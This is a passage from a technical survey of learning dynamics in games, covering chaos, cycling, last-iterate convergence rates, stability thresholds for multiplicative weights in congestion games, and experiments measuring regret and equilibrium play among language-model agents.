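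Low swap regret doesn't prevent chaos either. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* constructs six-agent games with two actions per agent in which continuous multiplicative weights produces chaotic play. Each agent's average swap regret still falls as 1/T, and the agents' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. Swap regret is easy to control here because an agent with two actions has few replacement rules. For example, "whenever I chose A, choose B instead" is the same as always choosing B.

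The six agents form two identical groups of three, and the theorem requires matching agents to start with the same strategy. A random starting point has zero probability of meeting this condition. In simulations, a slight mismatch grew until play left the chaotic pattern. Play then approached one of several cycles, depending on the exact mismatch, so the final outcome was still hard to predict.

When two agents take turns playing best responses in games with independent random payoffs, they reach a pure equilibrium from every starting point in about 88% of games with two actions per agent, about 39% with 10 actions, and about 5% with 100. Wiese and Heinrich (2021) proved in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics* that the share of convergent games with any given number of pure equilibria goes to zero as the number of agents or actions grows.

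More gradual learning can also fail to settle. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) studied random games in which agents have very many actions. They found that the range of settings in which learning reaches a stable point shrinks to nothing as the number of agents grows.

These figures don't show how often real groups fail to converge, because the payoffs in real games aren't random. Turn-taking agents always converge in congestion games, for instance, but a large game with random payoffs is almost never a congestion game.

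Learning can also be unpredictable in a deeper way than chaos. Andrade and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always decide whether play will reach a given region. Their proof uses the fact that learning in games can carry out any computation, so one can build a game in which play enters the region exactly when a given computer program stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. Better measurements of the starting point extend the forecast for a chaotic system, but here even exact knowledge of the game and the starting point may leave no general method except to run the system and wait. If play never enters the region, no amount of waiting will confirm that.

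### When cycling is better than equilibrium

Agents can do better when they fail to reach equilibrium. In Shapley's game, each agent expects 1/3 per round at equilibrium, for a total of 2/3. In the cycle, one agent or the other receives 1 in every round, which is the highest total the game allows. In the long run, each agent's average payoff fluctuates between about 0.41 and 0.59, always above the equilibrium payoff.

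Jordan's game gives a similar result. At equilibrium, the three agents have an expected payoff of 1/2 each, or 1.5 in total. If they instead take turns playing best responses, starting from heads, tails, tails, two of them differ from the next agent and receive 1 each. The remaining agent gains by switching, but its switch makes another agent match its neighbour, and that agent then gains by switching too. The switching never ends, but two agents receive 1 in every state, so the total is always 2, the most the game allows.

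In 2011, Kleinberg, Ligett, Piliouras and Tardos presented a game with a single equilibrium in which learning agents cycle and achieve much higher welfare than they would at equilibrium. In such a game, a welfare figure calculated at equilibrium is too low, because the agents never play the equilibrium.

Cycling doesn't always help. In zero-sum games the total payoff is fixed, so cycling can't change welfare. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* notes that the chaos in rock-paper-scissors doesn't lower the agents' average payoffs, because their regret goes to zero and each still receives the value of the game. But in the population games it studies, the agents learn with fixed step sizes and can have high regret. Although their interests are closely aligned, they persistently fail to coordinate their use of shared resources and do worse on average than at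 equilibrium.

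## Average behaviour and current behaviour: two meanings of convergence

Learning can converge in two senses. Time-average convergence means that the mean of play over all rounds so far approaches an equilibrium, while last-iterate convergence means that play in the current round approaches one. Last-iterate convergence implies time-average convergence, but not the reverse. In matching pennies, for example, agents can play heads and tails equally often over the long run while each shows the same side for hundreds of rounds in a row.

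### Gradient steps on xy

Suppose one agent chooses a number x, another chooses a number y, and the first pays the second xy. The first wants to minimise this product and the second wants to maximise it, so the only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Matching pennies has the same form if x and y measure how far each agent's probability of heads is from one half, but here x and y can be any size.

Each agent adjusts its number in proportion to the slope of its own cost, so x falls by ηy and y rises by ηx, where η is the step size. If they start at (1, 0) with η = 0.1 and move simultaneously, they go to (1, 0.1). Every move is at right angles to the line to the equilibrium, so it ends further away. Each round multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²), about 1.005 here, so after 100 rounds the distance has grown 1.64-fold. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax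 Optimization* (2021) proves that such steps diverge for every positive constant step size.

The agents circle the equilibrium about once every 63 rounds, so their positions mostly cancel out when averaged. The average of the first 100 positions is only 0.26 from the equilibrium. But the circles keep growing, and the average of the first 1,000 positions is 1.44 away. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that with a fixed step the average eventually diverges too.

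The same paper shows that taking turns prevents this. If the second agent responds to the first agent's new number, x² − ηxy + y² never changes. The distance therefore always stays within 3% of its starting value, and the average approaches the equilibrium.

*Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025) proves that plain gradient steps can even reach the equilibrium if some of them go backwards. Suppose both agents move at once, but the second steps the wrong way in odd rounds and the first in even rounds. Every two rounds then multiply both numbers by 1 − η², or 0.99. A programmer who controls both agents can arrange this, but self-interested agents would each have to step against their own interest half the time.

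### Why averages work in zero-sum games

In a two-agent zero-sum game with finitely many actions, low regret is enough to bring average strategies close to equilibrium. Let v be the first agent's average payment to the second, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be their average regrets. An action's expected cost is linear in the other agent's probabilities, so its average cost over all rounds equals its cost against the other agent's average strategy. The definition of regret then gives

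v ≤ lowest payment possible against the second agent's average strategy + ε₁

v ≥ highest payment possible against the first agent's average strategy − ε₂.

Combining these shows that the highest payment exceeds the lowest by at most ε₁ + ε₂, so the difference goes to zero as regret does. This difference is the duality gap of the two average strategies, the sum of what each agent could gain by switching strategy alone.

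The proof depends on v being one agent's loss and the other's gain. Suppose instead that two agents receive 2 and 1 if both choose A, 1 and 2 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. If they alternate between both choosing A and both choosing B, each averages 1.5 and neither has regret. Each agent's average strategy is half A and half B. But if they used these strategies independently, each would expect only 0.75. The first could expect 1 by always choosing A, so the average strategies aren't an equilibrium.

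*Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) points out that averaging can also fail when a learner's costs aren't convex. For example, if a cost is lowest at −1 and 1 and highest at 0, a learner that alternates between −1 and 1 has an average of 0, the worst point.

### Acting on a forecast

Agents can spiral inwards if they respond to where play is heading. In the extragradient method, both agents first take a trial step, then return to where they were and take the real step using the slopes at the trial point. From (1, 0), the trial step leads to (1, 0.1), where the first agent has a reason to lower x. The real step therefore leads to (0.99, 0.1), which is 0.995 from the equilibrium. Each round multiplies the squared distance by (1 − η²)² + η², a special case of a formula in *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* (2019).

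In a repeated game, agents can't see the slopes at a point nobody has played. They could play the trial points in odd rounds, but their regret could then grow in proportion to T against an adversary. The optimistic gradient method avoids this by using the previous round's slope. If g_t is the slope of an agent's cost in round t, the agent moves to

x_{t+1} = x_t − η[g_t + (g_t − g_{t−1})].

The term in round brackets is the latest change in the slope, so the agent predicts that the slope will change by the same amount again. On xy, this works about as well as the extragradient method.

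| Rule, with η = 0.1 and a starting distance of 1 | Distance after 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient steps | 1.64 | 145 |
| Average of those positions | 0.26 | 1.44 |
| Alternating gradient steps | about 1 | about 1 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| Optimistic gradient | 0.61 | 0.006 |

According to the textbook *Online Learning* (2019), Popov proved in 1980 that the optimistic method converges in a broad class of such problems. Interest revived with *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017), which aimed to stop cycling in generative adversarial networks. In these, one neural network produces artificial data and another tries to tell it from real data. Averaging helps little there because large networks are usually impractical to average.

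### Linear convergence and its hidden constant

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization*, proved that current play can converge linearly in two-agent zero-sum matrix games, meaning the bound on its error shrinks by a fixed percentage per round. The result requires each agent to learn the expected cost of every action in each round. It holds for the optimistic gradient method in every such game, and for optimistic multiplicative weights if the equilibrium is unique. Linear convergence also depends on the shape of the strategy set, and Wei and colleagues constructed a game with a curved set where convergence isn't linear.

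The percentage by which the distance from equilibrium shrinks each round depends on the game and can be tiny. Suppose one agent chooses x₁ and x₂, the other chooses y₁ and y₂, and the payment between them is x₁y₁ + 0.01x₂y₂. With the extragradient method and η = 0.1, the first pair's distance from equilibrium halves every 139 rounds, but the second pair's takes about 1.4 million rounds to halve. Larger steps can speed this up, but the first pair no longer converges once η reaches 1. An analyst who doesn't know the payoffs therefore can't turn a linear rate into a number of rounds.

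Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis (2020), in *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games*, studied agents who all use the optimistic gradient method with a small constant step. They proved that the total the agents could gain by each switching alone from their current strategies after T rounds falls at least as fast as 1/√T. The theorem covers smooth monotone games in which strategies can be any numbers and agents see the exact slopes of their own payoffs. In a monotone game, when the agents move from one joint strategy to another, the resulting change in their slopes never pushes them, on balance, further in the same direction. The zero-sum game in which one agent chooses x to minimise xy and the other chooses y to maximise it is monotone, and so are some games with many agents.

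The 1/√T rate for current play is the best possible for the optimistic gradient method and similar rules with fixed coefficients. For any step size η, one can choose a game with payment xy/(η√T) in which the agents cover only about 39% of the distance to equilibrium in T rounds. The amount they could still gain by changing strategy is proportional to the multiplier 1/(η√T), so it remains of order 1/√T. For the same method, the gap for average strategies falls as 1/T. Some accelerated rules also reach 1/T for current play, according to *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026).

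The constants in the theorem are large. For xy with a starting distance of 1 from equilibrium and the largest step the theorem allows, the bound falls below 1 only after about 2.9 billion rounds, although the agents halve that distance about every 31,000 rounds. Golowich and colleagues didn't try to optimise the constants.

### Rules that remember too much

Optimistic multiplicative weights has no comparable bound. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, showed this with a game in which the first agent pays the second these amounts:

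| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

At equilibrium, the first agent plays Top 99% of the time and the second plays Left 49.5% of the time. If both start at 50%, the second agent earns more from Right and shifts towards it. This makes Top much better for the first agent, who soon plays it almost always.

Left's payoff to the second agent then exceeds Right's by at most 0.01 per round, so the agent drifts back towards Left very slowly. Meanwhile, the first agent keeps accumulating evidence in favour of Top. When the second agent passes 49.5% Left, Bottom has the lower loss, but Top still has the better long-run record, so the first agent keeps playing it while the second overshoots. If the second agent reaches 75% Left, for example, the first agent's loss is about 0.51, when Bottom would reduce it to 0.25.

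The agents eventually converge, in ever smaller loops. But if we replace 0.51 with 0.5 + δ, the gap is still large after a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ. So no bound that depends only on the number of actions and rounds can go to zero as the number of rounds grows. Wei and colleagues' linear rate is consistent with this because its constants can become arbitrarily bad as δ shrinks. Cai and colleagues proved the result for fixed step sizes and expect it to hold for decreasing ones too.

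The optimistic gradient method forgets faster because it adjusts the current probability and caps it at 100%. Once the first agent always plays Top, further evidence for Top has no effect, so the agent can respond soon after Bottom becomes the better choice.

Orabona (June 2026) proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* that optimistic multiplicative weights converges with a small enough constant step size, even when there are several equilibria. The theorem covers smooth zero-sum problems in which each agent's cost is convex in its own strategy, but it gives no convergence rate.

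### Results from 2026

Convergence is slower when agents see only their own payoffs. In *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics*, Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted a method from *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025). In that method, each agent privately runs a low-regret rule and keeps its current play close to the average of that rule's proposals, and there are already theoretical guarantees for that average.

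Under the private rule, an agent needs to know how its latest proposal would have done against the other agent's latest proposal, though both agents play averages. Because payoffs are linear, the agent can work this out from the difference between successive phases of play, but in phase t this multiplies its measurement errors by about t. Phase t therefore lasts about t³ rounds, and the first t phases take about t⁴/4 rounds in total. The gap after t phases is of order 1/t, so it falls as T^(−1/4) in the number of rounds T, and making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

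*The Harder Path* (2026) shows that payoff-only feedback limits how fast current play can converge. In zero-sum matrix games, the root-mean-square gap of current play can't in general fall faster than T^(−1/4), while averages can reach T^(−1/2). Near a mixed equilibrium, the actions an agent uses are almost equally good, so the agent learns little from their payoffs about which is better. To learn more, it has to keep trying strategies away from the equilibrium.

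In the other new results, agents have more information. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, August 2026) analyses a forward-looking version of multiplicative weights. Each agent makes a trial step so large that it is almost a best response, then takes a small real step based on the trial. The gap shrinks by a fixed percentage per round, but the rule doesn't have low regret against arbitrary opponents. No one yet knows whether any rule can achieve a linear rate that depends only on the size of the game.

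Regret matching, the basis of the strongest poker programs, chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. Under some standard versions, current play can fail to converge. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, September 2026) studies a related method whose step size is the inverse of the overall size of an agent's accumulated regrets. That size grows to a finite limit, so the step size settles too. Play always converges to a single equilibrium, and near a unique equilibrium it converges linearly if the final step size is small enough. Li and Huang could measure the limit accurately in 184 of 216 random test games, and the condition held in all 184.

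In October, *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) extended linear convergence rates to some games with many agents that aren't zero-sum. A game is harmonic if, at every combination of actions, the gains and losses from all possible switches by a single agent cancel out after suitable weighting. In matching pennies, for example, the loser would gain as much by switching as the winner would lose by switching.

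| Result | Games | What each agent learns in a round | Convergence of current play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Two-agent zero-sum matrix games | Expected cost of every action | Linear, at a rate that depends on the game |
| Golowich and colleagues | Smooth monotone games with unbounded strategies | Exact slope of its own cost | T^(−1/2) |
| Maiti and colleagues | Two-agent zero-sum games with payoffs linear in each strategy | Payoff of the strategy it played | T^(−1/4), with high probability |
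| Fasoulakis and colleagues | Two-agent zero-sum matrix games | Expected payoff of every action, also at a trial point | Linear, at a rate that depends on the game; proved all the way to equilibrium only if it is unique |
| Li and Huang | Two-agent zero-sum matrix games | Expected payoff of every action, also at a trial point | Always converges; linear near a unique equilibrium if the step condition holds |
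| Lazarsfeld and colleagues | Harmonic games that meet a mild regularity condition | Expected cost of every action | Linear, at a rate that depends on the game |

### What an overseer can conclude

Suppose a theorem guarantees that trips average at most 30 minutes over 1,000 days. Trips could take 20 minutes on 900 days and two hours on the other 100. An overseer who checks a randomly chosen day will find a trip of at most 30 minutes on average, and trips can take two hours or more on at most a quarter of the days. But the two-hour days could be consecutive and could include today.

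Average strategies near equilibrium are even weaker evidence about play in a particular round. When two agents take turns updating their strategies in the game with payoff xy, their average position approaches the equilibrium, but their current position is never noticeably closer to it than at the start. Even when current play converges, a randomly chosen round may not be near equilibrium within a reasonable time. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (2025) studies optimistic multiplicative weights in zero-sum games with two actions per agent. The smallest gap to equilibrium in the first T rounds falls at least as fast as T^(−1/6), but no bound of the form T^(−c), with c > 0, holds across all these games for the expected gap in a random round.

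A last-iterate bound with a known rate and constants lets an overseer choose a round after which the gap stays below a given level. In Golowich and colleagues' proof, some early round must have a small gap, and from then on the gap can grow by at most a constant factor. However, a small gap means only that no agent can gain much by changing only its own strategy. The overseer still needs a price-of-anarchy bound to know whether the outcome is good for the group.

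Last-iterate theorems also require every agent to follow a suitable rule, while an agent's regret bound can hold whatever the others do. Some of these theorems guarantee only that strategies averaged over many possible runs are near equilibrium, so a single run may still end far from it. In *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, Zhang and Stella (2026) proved that with noisy payoffs, their rule for zero-sum games settles only to within a margin of equilibrium that grows with the noise. They also point out that if the game changes, a time average still includes play from the old game.

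An overseer who can't calculate the gap may be able to estimate it from the agents' records. Near a unique equilibrium, Li and Huang's measure of accumulated regret grows each round by an amount roughly proportional to the squared gap. In tests on two small poker games, a similar quantity tracked the gap closely.

### Why the guarantees cover only special games

Proofs of last-iterate convergence usually need a quantity that measures progress. In potential games this is the potential, and in zero-sum games it is often the distance to equilibrium, because the agents' combined payoff gradient never points away from an equilibrium. In harmonic games, with suitable weights, the combined gradient is exactly perpendicular to the direction of a particular equilibrium, so a small correction from optimism is enough to make circling agents converge.

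Optimistic steps can't make every equilibrium attractive. Suppose one agent chooses x, the other chooses y, both want xy to be large, and both start at the same small positive number. The point (0, 0) is still an equilibrium, since neither agent can gain by moving from it alone. But with η = 0.1, plain gradient steps take the agents 10% further from it each round, and optimistic steps soon take them about 11% further. If x and y have an upper limit, the agents reach it and stop at a better equilibrium, and the potential xy increases along the way.

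A general game can combine both kinds of incentive, and then neither the potential nor the distance to equilibrium has to improve every round. The impossibility theorems in the previous section show that no rule in certain broad classes converges in every game. Equilibria are also so hard to compute that probably no rule could quickly bring current play very close to one in every game.

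## Large learning steps in congestion games

The three drivers in an earlier example could keep switching roads together forever, even though their game had a potential. Large populations of learning agents can overshoot in the same way if they all react strongly to the same information at once.

Consider a nonatomic game with two identical roads. If a fraction x of the drivers use the first road, a trip costs x^p there and (1 − x)^p on the second, so a trip costs 1 when everyone takes the same road. An even split is both the equilibrium and the optimum, so the price of anarchy is exactly 1. All drivers start with the same probabilities and use multiplicative weights with step size a. Each day they multiply their odds of taking the first road, x/(1 − x), by

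exp(−a[x^p − (1 − x)^p]).

Suppose costs are linear (p = 1) and 40% of drivers start on the first road. With a = 2, that road's share is 49.9% the next day and almost exactly 50% after that. With a = 10, it jumps to 83%, drops to 0.65% and then reaches 99.2%. From then on, nearly all the drivers switch roads together every day, and the average trip costs 0.99 instead of 0.5.

### The stability threshold

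The slope of the update at the even split shows when this happens. Suppose the share is ½ + d, where d is small. The logarithm of the odds is then about 4d, and the difference between the roads' costs is about p · 2^(2−p) · d. Subtracting a times this difference from 4d and dividing by 4 gives the next day's imbalance:

d → (1 − ap/2^p) d.

If ap/2^p is between 1 and 2, the drivers overshoot, but by less each time. If it is above 2, every overshoot is larger than the last. The equilibrium is therefore stable when

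a < 2^(p+1)/p.

For linear costs, the threshold is 4. With a = 10, the imbalance is multiplied by −4, so an excess of one percentage point on one road becomes an excess of about four points on the other.

*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* proves that above the threshold, play eventually alternates between two mirror-image splits. As a grows, the splits approach the extremes where everyone takes the same road. Each trip then costs nearly 1, compared with 1/2^p at the optimum, so the ratio of average cost to optimal cost approaches 2^p.

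| p | Threshold for a | Average cost ÷ optimum, as a grows | Worst equilibrium ratio in any nonatomic network with costs of degree p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.626 |
| 3 | 5.33 | 8 | 1.896 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 2.151 |

The loss can be large even just above the threshold. For p = 3 and a = 6, the average trip takes 5.2 times as long as it would at the optimum.

Being below the threshold isn't always enough either, because the slope describes only how small imbalances change. With p = 4 and a = 7, if 40% of drivers start on the first road, they converge to the even split. If 10% start there, the share ends up swinging between about 6% and 94%, at 11.5 times the optimal cost. Metaxas and Sapsis (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, found that a stable equilibrium can also coexist with cycles and chaos when drivers keep a running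 estimate of the risk of a rare disruption on one road.

### From cycles to chaos

Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* that such cycles occur with only two agents and two identical links. When both agents start with the same probabilities, the example follows the linear map above with a = 5. The paper also reports chaos when the links have different costs.

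Chotibut and colleagues extended these results to large populations and showed that rising demand is enough to cause instability. The step a depends on how strongly drivers react to each minute of delay and on how many minutes a trip would take if everyone chose the same road. If demand doubles and drivers react to each minute as before, a doubles when travel time is proportional to traffic and grows 16-fold when travel time is proportional to the fourth power of traffic. Every such system therefore has a level of demand above which its equilibrium is unstable.

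Unequal roads can make the daily split of drivers change in more complicated ways. Suppose a trip costs 0.3x on the first road and 0.7(1 − x) on the second, so the equilibrium puts 70% of drivers on the first. The equilibrium becomes unstable when a exceeds about 9.5. With a = 15 and a start at 50%, the share on the first road over the next seven days is 95%, 31%, 99%, 65%, 80%, 48% and 96%, with no obvious pattern. With a = 20 and a start at 20%, the share settles into a three-day cycle of about 13%, 100% and 97%.

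Li and Yorke proved that if a continuous rule for updating a single number has a cycle of length three, like the three-day cycle here, it has cycles of every length. It also has uncountably many starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate. Chotibut and colleagues proved that this kind of chaos occurs on any two unequal roads with linear costs once demand is high enough. A typical path under Li–Yorke chaos need not look erratic, however. At a = 20 the theorem applies, but drivers who start at 20% repeat the same three days forever.

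In all these linear examples, the long-run average share on each road is exactly its equilibrium share. For the unequal roads, the logarithm of the odds changes by −a(x − 0.7) each day. It stays within fixed limits, so these changes must average out to zero, and x must average 0.7. Each road's average cost also equals its equilibrium cost. Drivers still pay more than at equilibrium, because most of them use a road on the days when it is crowded. Chotibut and colleagues showed that the average trip costs

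1 + variance of x/(b(1 − b))

times the optimum, where b is the first road's equilibrium share. For the three-day cycle, that is about 1.78. An analyst who had only monthly averages for each road would see a system in perfect equilibrium, although its drivers were paying 78% too much.

*Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (2026) studies the long-run statistics of the same two-road map. These statistics can give the average cost even when nobody can predict the traffic on a particular day, because the formula uses only the variance.

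### Other rules and mixed populations

Multiplicative weights is one of the follow-the-regularized-leader rules, which favour actions with a good record but penalize concentrating on too few of them. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021) proved in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* that, for any fixed step size, a large class of these rules also becomes chaotic on two unequal linear roads as demand grows. Piliouras and colleagues found chaos under projected gradient descent too, which adjusts the probabilities directly rather than their odds.

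Drivers in these models all learn at the same speed, but traffic can also become chaotic when their speeds differ. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* allows any mixture of step sizes and starting probabilities. In one example, half the population has a step three times as large as the other half's. When both steps are small, traffic settles. As the steps increase in proportion, traffic begins to cycle and then becomes chaotic. Total traffic on each road still averages its equilibrium value, but the average for each group generally doesn't. A simulation with 999 types of driver was also chaotic.

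The chaos theorem in that paper requires every type of driver to learn fast enough, so it doesn't show that a few fast learners can destabilise a population of slow ones. On two identical linear roads, small imbalances die out if the average learning step across drivers is below 4. If 90% of drivers have a step of 1 and 10% have a step of 20, the average is 2.9, which meets this condition.

### Why the price-of-anarchy bound doesn't prevent this

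Nonatomic games with linear costs are smooth, which limits the average cost of low-regret play to 4/3 of the optimum. The alternating drivers' average cost is almost twice the optimum. The 4/3 limit doesn't apply to them because their regret never goes to zero. With a = 10, each driver's cost averages 0.986 a day, but it would have averaged 0.5 if the driver had always used the same road, so the average regret is 0.486 a day. For a fixed step, the general bound on average regret falls only to a/8, which is 1.25 here.

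With this regret included, the smoothness formula bounds the average cost of a trip at 4/3 × (0.5 + 0.486), or about 1.31. This bound is correct but useless, since no trip can cost more than 1.

Chotibut and colleagues proved that when agents choose between two roads with linear costs, their average regret is proportional to the variance of traffic around equilibrium. Low regret would therefore rule out lasting oscillations as well as high costs. In zero-sum games, by contrast, agents can cycle forever while their regret vanishes.

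### Which step sizes are realistic?

Piliouras and colleagues argue that steps small enough for convergence are implausible among independent agents. If N is the total demand and each road's delay is its traffic to the power p, then a is about εN^p, where ε measures how strongly an agent reacts to one unit of delay. The best ε is about 2^p/(pN^p), so an agent would have to know the total demand and how steeply delays rise to choose it. Chotibut and colleagues add that people whose steps are tiny are hardly learning.

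Agents can avoid some of this difficulty by scaling the delays. Suppose each driver divides every delay by the longest one seen so far on either road, then uses a step of η. One of the two roads always carries at least half the traffic, so the longest delay seen is at least 1/2^p of the worst possible delay. The effective step a is then at most 2^p · η, which is below the threshold if η is less than 2/p. This condition doesn't depend on demand and is the same for any number of identical roads, so a driver needs only a rough idea of how steeply delays rise to choose η.

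This caution can make learning slow. Suppose there are ten identical roads, each with a delay that grows as the fourth power of its traffic, and η = 0.3. If the drivers have ever seen all the traffic on a single road, they will treat ordinary delays as negligible and take about 5,800 rounds to halve a small imbalance.

Palaiopanos and colleagues found another remedy, which is to multiply each action's probability by 1 − ε × cost instead of (1 − ε)^cost and then rescale. Agents that do this converge to a Nash equilibrium in every atomic congestion game, from any start that gives every action some probability. They may use different values of ε, provided that 1 − ε × cost is always positive. To choose ε, an agent therefore still needs an upper limit on its own costs, and that limit may depend on demand.

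Some rules for adjusting step sizes during learning fail to prevent chaos, as *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023) reports. According to *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022), agents can also avoid chaos by gradually discounting old experience, though Metaxas and Sapsis note that this holds only under certain conditions.

Steps that shrink towards zero eventually fall below the threshold if demand stays fixed. If a starts at A and falls as A/√t, then on two linear roads it falls to the threshold of 4 after (A/4)² rounds, which means 7 rounds for A = 10 and 62,500 for A = 1,000. With fourth-power costs, doubling demand multiplies the number of rounds by 256. Piliouras and colleagues estimate that with m routes and costs of degree p, the number of rounds needed for regret to become small relative to the equilibrium cost grows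 at least as m^(2p). For ten routes and fourth-power costs, this is on the order of 100 million rounds.

Chotibut and colleagues also point out that growing demand can cancel out the shrinking steps. With linear costs, demand that grows in proportion to √t can keep a population chaotic forever. But after 10,000 rounds, demand would be 100 times its initial level, which no road network could accommodate.

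As practical evidence, they cite simulations in which 20 devices choose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and Exp3 did not settle and did worse than a simple greedy rule. The researchers who ran the simulations attributed this to slow stabilisation, so the results are stronger evidence that cautious learning takes too long than that real systems are chaotic.

### Staggered updates and inertia

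Agents can also avoid overshooting if they don't all react at once. Suppose a random fraction q of the drivers update their probabilities each day. Near the even split, the population behaves as if its step were qa. With linear costs and a = 10, the equilibrium is stable if fewer than 40% of drivers update each day. If a quarter update, the share on the first road goes from 40% to 50.8% and then to 49.9%. If all of them update, it goes from 40% to 83% and then to 0.65%.

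Inertia has a similar effect on drivers who play best responses. Suppose each driver in the three-driver game who would gain from switching roads tosses a coin and switches only on heads. If all three start on road A, they reach a pure equilibrium after 2.4 rounds on average.

Tossing a coin to decide whether to switch isn't enough for a large population. Suppose 510 of a thousand commuters are on one of two identical roads and 490 are on the other. Each of the 510 would gain by switching if no one else did. If they each toss a coin, about 255 switch, leaving about 255 on one road and 745 on the other. Only ten need to switch to balance the roads, so each of the 510 should switch with a probability of about 2%. Commuters can calculate this probability if they know how many drivers use each road, but not if they know only that the other road is faster.

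## What the theorems imply for populations of AI agents

The bounds on a group's outcome assume that the agents have low regret or have reached an equilibrium, and that the game's payoffs are known. Language models are not designed to follow multiplicative weights or any other rule with a proven regret bound, so experiments are needed to test whether agents built from them have low regret or reach an equilibrium.

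### Is their regret low?

Regret guarantees concern the long run, but experiments last a finite number of rounds. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed two tests for short records. One counts how often average regret falls from one round to the next and checks whether flips of a fair coin could produce that count. The other fits a power of the number of rounds to total regret. An exponent below 1 suggests that average regret is shrinking.

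In each round, a model read the losses of both actions in every earlier round and chose the probability of playing each action next. The prompt didn't mention regret. Over 25 rounds of random or smoothly changing losses, GPT-4's total regret after T rounds grew roughly like T^p, with p between 0.35 and 0.65. In repeated games with two to four players, p ranged from 0.63 to 0.80. GPT-4o also played 500 rounds, with the history condensed to each action's total loss, and p was about 0.85 in three of four settings. At that rate, halving average regret takes about 100 times as many rounds, compared with four times when regret grows like √T.

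These models are now at least two generations out of date, and an agent can pass both tests even if its average regret doesn't approach zero. Suppose an agent's regret is 10 in the first round and 1 in every later round. It passes both tests because its average regret falls every round and its fitted exponent over 25 rounds is about 0.42, but its average regret never drops below 1.

GPT-4 failed on harder loss sequences. In one, the action it had just given the higher probability had a loss of 10, and the other had a loss of 0. An agent that is nearly certain of its choice then loses almost 10 a round, while always playing the better of the two actions would lose at most 5 a round on average. GPT-4's exponent was 1.13. In another sequence, the high loss alternated between the actions with some noise, and the exponent was 1.96. But follow-the-regularized-leader, which provably has low regret,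 only got its exponent down to 0.98 there, so 25 rounds are also too few to conclude with much confidence that a learner has high regret.

Park and colleagues then trained separate Transformers, the type of network behind language models, to minimise regret directly on generated cost sequences, without labels for the correct actions. They proved that with a single self-attention layer, this training can produce the follow-the-regularized-leader algorithm. The trained networks had exponents of 0.75 or less on both hostile sequences, although the first test didn't confirm the improvement.

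The best evidence on newer models comes from a game that wasn't designed to measure regret. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), each of six players starts with 40 units and puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all savings with a known probability.

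In some games, one model played with five scripted partners that always contributed 4. Their contributions alone filled the pool, so the model's best fixed action was to contribute nothing, and its regret equaled whatever it contributed.

| Model | Average regret over ten rounds (maximum 40) | Part contributed after the pool was full |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.9 | 0.0 |
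| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 32.9 | 16.2 |

The model's early contributions could have been sensible, because it didn't know that its partners would keep contributing. It was not sensible to contribute once the pool was full, but some of those contributions may have been arithmetic errors, because the prompt didn't show the running total. Ten rounds are too few to show whether average regret would eventually have gone to zero.

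The models may also have been pursuing something other than their own payoff. When six copies of a model played with no risk of catastrophe, four of the five models still contributed an average of 18 to 37 units each, which could only lower their own payoffs. When instructed that only their own final payoff mattered, three of those four contributed less than 5 units, while Grok 4.20 still contributed about 37. An analyst who doesn't know an agent's goal can't calculate its regret relative to that goal.

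Asking a model about a game isn't a reliable substitute for measuring how it plays. When questioned in separate calls, three models mostly identified which strategy had the higher payoff at each level of risk, but when they played, they contributed almost the same amount whatever the risk.

### Do they settle where theory predicts?

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had 18 GPT-4o agents choose routes for 40 rounds. The first game has two routes, and each driver on a route with n drivers has a cost of 10n + 210. At equilibrium, nine drivers take each route, and each has a cost of 300. The second game adds a free connector, as in Braess's paradox. A driver who uses it avoids both fixed costs of 210 but takes both congested roads. At equilibrium, all 18 drivers use it and each has a cost of 360, although the best possible assignment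 of drivers to routes has an average cost of about 298.

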